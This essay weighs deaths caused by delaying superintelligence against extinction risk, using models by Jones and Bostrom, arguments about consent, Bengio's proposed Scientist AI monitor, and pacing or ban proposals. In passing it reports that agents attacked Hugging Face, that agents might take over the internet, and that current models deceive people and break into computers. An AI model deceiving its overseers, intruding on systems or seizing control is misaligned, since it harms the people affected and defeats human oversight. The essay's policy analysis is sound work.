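Suppose a superintelligence would either end all deaths at once or kill everyone. If it were switched on a year later, 62 million people would die during the wait, while extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. Since 62 million is about 0.75% of 8.2 billion, the delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. The required reduction is slightly smaller when the risk is high, because the 62 million would have lived only if the AI had turned out well. At a 20% chance of extinction, it is about 0.6 points.

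The annual death count is fairly reliable, but AI will not prevent every death, since some people would still drown or be murdered. If AI eventually prevented half of all deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 31 million more deaths.

The number of deaths caused by delaying AI depends less on how quickly the cures take effect than on whether a year's delay in AI delays them by a full year. If deaths fell steadily to zero over the 20 years after AI arrived, starting a year later would push the whole decline back by a year, and 62 million more people would still die. But if slow trials and a shortage of factories are holding cures back, people can work on those problems while they wait for AI. A year's delay in AI might then delay the cures by only three months.

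Counting lives also gives a death at 90 the same weight as a death at nine. Suppose AI would give everyone 20 extra years of life. The average person now has about 40 years left, so extinction would take 60 years from each person, while a year's delay would take 20 years from each of 62 million people. This lowers the bar to 0.25 percentage points. But if AI also stopped ageing, a 90-year-old who died before it arrived would lose centuries, just as a child would, and the bar would go back up to about 0.75 points.

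Counting future generations changes the acceptable level of risk more than any other consideration. If 100 million people were born every year for the next 10,000 years, extinction now would prevent a trillion births.

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Cut in the chance of extinction that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths | 62 million lives | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 31 million lives | 0.38 points |
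| A year's delay in AI delays cures by three months | 15.5 million lives | 0.19 points |
| AI would add 20 years to each life | 1.2 billion years of life | 0.25 points |
| AI would end all deaths, and a trillion future people count too | 62 million lives | 0.006 points |

Delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that a superintelligence might reduce, such as nuclear war. If those dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by another 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. For someone who counts the lives of future people, this extinction risk would matter far more than the 62 million deaths.

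Nobody knows how much a year of safety work would lower the risk of catastrophe. If only people now alive count and AI would end all deaths, whether a year's delay is justified depends on the size of that risk and how much of it the delay would remove. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the risk at 0.12%, so they should reject the delay even if it removed the risk completely. The concerned experts put it at 20%, so they should accept the delay if it removed at least about a thirtieth of the risk.

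### Why longer life matters more than wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. He starts from estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, which is about six times the roughly $40,000 that person consumes in a year.

In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, a 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so people should use AI. As they grow richer, though, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

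How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula:

well-being = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption compared with today's, and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. The constant ū is set so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption. When γ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have run a one in three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the risk from a year of AI is as bad as losing 12% of a year's consumption, and they should never switch it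 on. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

In his second model, people face the whole risk when they first use the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for each of three possible benefits.

| Value of γ | 10% growth a year | 10% growth and lives of 200 years | Unlimited wealth, but no longer lives |
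|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth raises well-being only from 6 to 7, so people whose consumption would otherwise never grow should risk at most one seventh, or 14%, to get it. Ordinary growth would bring much of that gain anyway, which halves the figure to 7.1%. The value of extra years of life does not diminish in this way. A person loses the same thing by dying of cancer as by dying in an AI catastrophe, so medical progress can justify much more risk than wealth can. If Jones is right, Amodei's hope of curing diseases is a much stronger reason to accept danger than Altman's hope of general abundance.

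The estimates behind the $250,000 figure mostly come from what people accept for taking small risks, such as extra pay for dangerous jobs. A builder who takes a one in 10,000 risk of death for an extra $1,000 would probably not take a one in four risk for $2.5 million. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would disagree.

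Jones finds that giving more weight to the future can make even a 90% risk acceptable if AI lengthens lives, since every later generation would live longer too. But he compares building AI with never building it, and later generations would live just as long if people built a safer AI ten years later. Jones himself notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

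In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only people already alive and reaches a very different answer. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everybody's chance of dying each year as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so that people lived for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

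(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Average life expectancy does not show how unevenly the years are shared. Killing 97.1% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would raise it slightly, from 40 years to 40.6. Bostrom does not offer the 97% figure as advice, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

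His next model lets people wait while the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting is worthwhile only until the risk reaches

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these waiting times.

| Fall in risk each year | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
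|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

These waiting times are probably too short, because Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. That gives an average of 40 more years of life, but it also implies about 205 million deaths a year, when the actual number is 62 million. Most people die late in life, so fewer than a third as many people would die during a short delay as his model assumes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using the actual number of deaths lengthens the best wait from eight months to about ten years.

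Bostrom also expects safety work to progress fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can learn more from a finished system than from guesses about it. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers could launch early if tests went well and wait if they went badly. This works only if developers are willing to act on bad results, and OpenAI's failure to act on the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack gives some reason to doubt that they would.

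The best launch date also differs from person to person, since the old and the sick have the least time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the badly off would generally favour an earlier launch. But many grandparents would put their grandchildren's safety before their own chance of a cure.

### Who may agree to the risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future people and never mentions consent. Surgeons ask the patient before they operate, but a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds one.

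In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine a taxi ride with their two closest family members. A bridge is beginning to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Nearly everyone would refuse. But the example leaves out the main benefit of AI, and would be fairer if one passenger were having a heart attack. That passenger might want the driver to jump even if everyone else refused.

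People impose some risks on one another without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but the danger from each journey is tiny and most pedestrians also benefit from cars. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year, and most such accidents would kill few people or none. A 1% chance of extinction would be far larger than any risk governments normally let companies impose on the public, and extinction would leave no one to compensate.

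Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a permanent ban, because someone would always refuse. A majority vote would let most people risk the lives of the rest, including children too young to vote. If the majority refused, though, some of the minority would die of diseases that AI might have cured. Many people would say killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority before taking the risk.

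Leaving the decision to the companies has another drawback. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that people who care mainly about their own survival have reason to take bigger risks than would be best for humanity. An ageing company head might therefore want to launch sooner than most people would.

The best evidence of what the public wants comes mostly from rich countries. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and people in countries with fewer doctors might answer differently. Few respondents could have had a clear idea of the risks and benefits, since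 experts disagree about both.

### Cures from AI that does not act

People may not have to choose between cures and safety. If narrow AI tools such as AlphaFold could deliver half of the cures that superintelligence would, a year without superintelligence would lead to half as many preventable deaths.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, wants to go further. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world very well but have no goals in it. One part would come up with theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Suppose a chemist asks how likely a drug is to damage the liver. If the system gives a 70% chance to a theory under which the risk is 1%, and 30% to one under which it is 40%, it answers about 13%. Scientist AI would treat what people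 write as evidence, without trying to imitate or please them. Bengio founded an organisation called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI to screen the actions of other AIs. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if that chance was too high.

Many people doubt that a Scientist AI could provide most of the benefits. Amodei's virtual biologist runs experiments. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI agents will outperform AI tools because agents can choose what to look at and try next. Companies would also earn more from agents that could replace workers. A user could easily turn a Scientist AI into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having another program carry out the answer.

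The time people would lose by keeping control depends on the work. If a person needed a day to approve each step, a hundred computer experiments that take an hour each would take 104 days instead of four. But four rounds of animal experiments that take six months each would take two years and four days instead of two years. Medicine has many slow experiments, so it may be one of the fields where people would lose the least time by doing without agents. They would lose more in the early search for a drug, where researchers test thousands of possibilities.

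Even an aligned superintelligence could not solve every problem that people left for it. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if nobody agrees to slow AI down. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse say people could leave some of the resulting problems to an aligned superintelligence, but not those that arrive before it does or that early decisions might settle permanently. For example, terrorists might use weaker AI to design a deadly virus, or a small group might use AI to seize a government. A superintelligence built later could not undo the deaths, and might serve the people who had taken power.

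### Going faster

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". By the same standard, rushing AI would also be murder if it caused deaths that more care could have prevented. Andreessen doesn't draw this conclusion because he thinks it is a mistake to expect AI to turn on people.

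Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also thinks the danger is imaginary. According to an opinion article in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, he called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero. Someone who thinks there will never be any risk has no reason to accept even a day's delay. But Huang's estimate only runs to 2030, and a superintelligence built in 2035 might still be dangerous.

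Governments also want speed because they fear falling behind. Rendall and colleagues argue that an American race against China could end in a Chinese victory, lead to war, or cause both countries to lose control of their AI. They write that China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so.

### A slower pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also worried that a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He believes even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

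Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He says that trying to solve alignment with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can learn a lot from them. Bostrom also thinks a delay is worth more when it comes late.

Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies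 could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible had never been released.

The other two steps depend on governments. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Beijing dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Coordination between companies faces a legal challenge from plaintiffs in California, who sued leading AI companies on 18 September, claiming that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law by giving subscribers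 less for their money.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, allow testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slow the most advanced AI more generally. By then, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, and the White House had recommended similar measures in a voluntary accord with AI companies. The White House had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

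Amodei says AI doesn't carry a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that weighs cures against a single probability. But no one can measure how much careful work has lowered the risk, and the company doing the work has a reason to be optimistic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei claims good practice can make the risk small enough but doesn't show it. He also thinks Anthropic, by staying in front, encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, even if it encourages them to be more careful too.

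### Prohibition until somebody shows it is safe

Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The requirement of public support is close to the majority consent that Häggström wants. The statement also says that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, so it is not a call to give up on AI medicine.

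In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement that shows how a ban might work. The United States and China would lead a group of countries in limiting the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. Inspectors would keep track of AI chips, and the agreement would forbid research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using current AI systems.

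A long ban needs much stronger evidence of danger than a short delay does. If a superintelligence would end all deaths, a 20-year ban would allow more than 1.2 billion deaths at today's death rate, equal to about 15% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the ban would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 15 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain without a ban, so they would easily accept that tradeoff. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could accept it only by also counting future people, or by expecting narrow tools to provide most of the cures in the meantime.

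Bostrom lists many ways a ban or pause could go wrong. Work might move to military projects or to countries that refused to join, and enforcing the rules might require a dangerous amount of surveillance. If chips kept improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended. Governments might also never lift a ban, even after researchers made superintelligence reasonably safe. The draft agreement would address some of these problems by restricting chips and research as well as training, but that would require more inspectors with wider powers.

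The researchers who drafted the agreement admitted that the political will for it did not yet exist. By early December 2026, no country appeared to have adopted a ban on superintelligence or the kind of legal speed limit Amodei wants.
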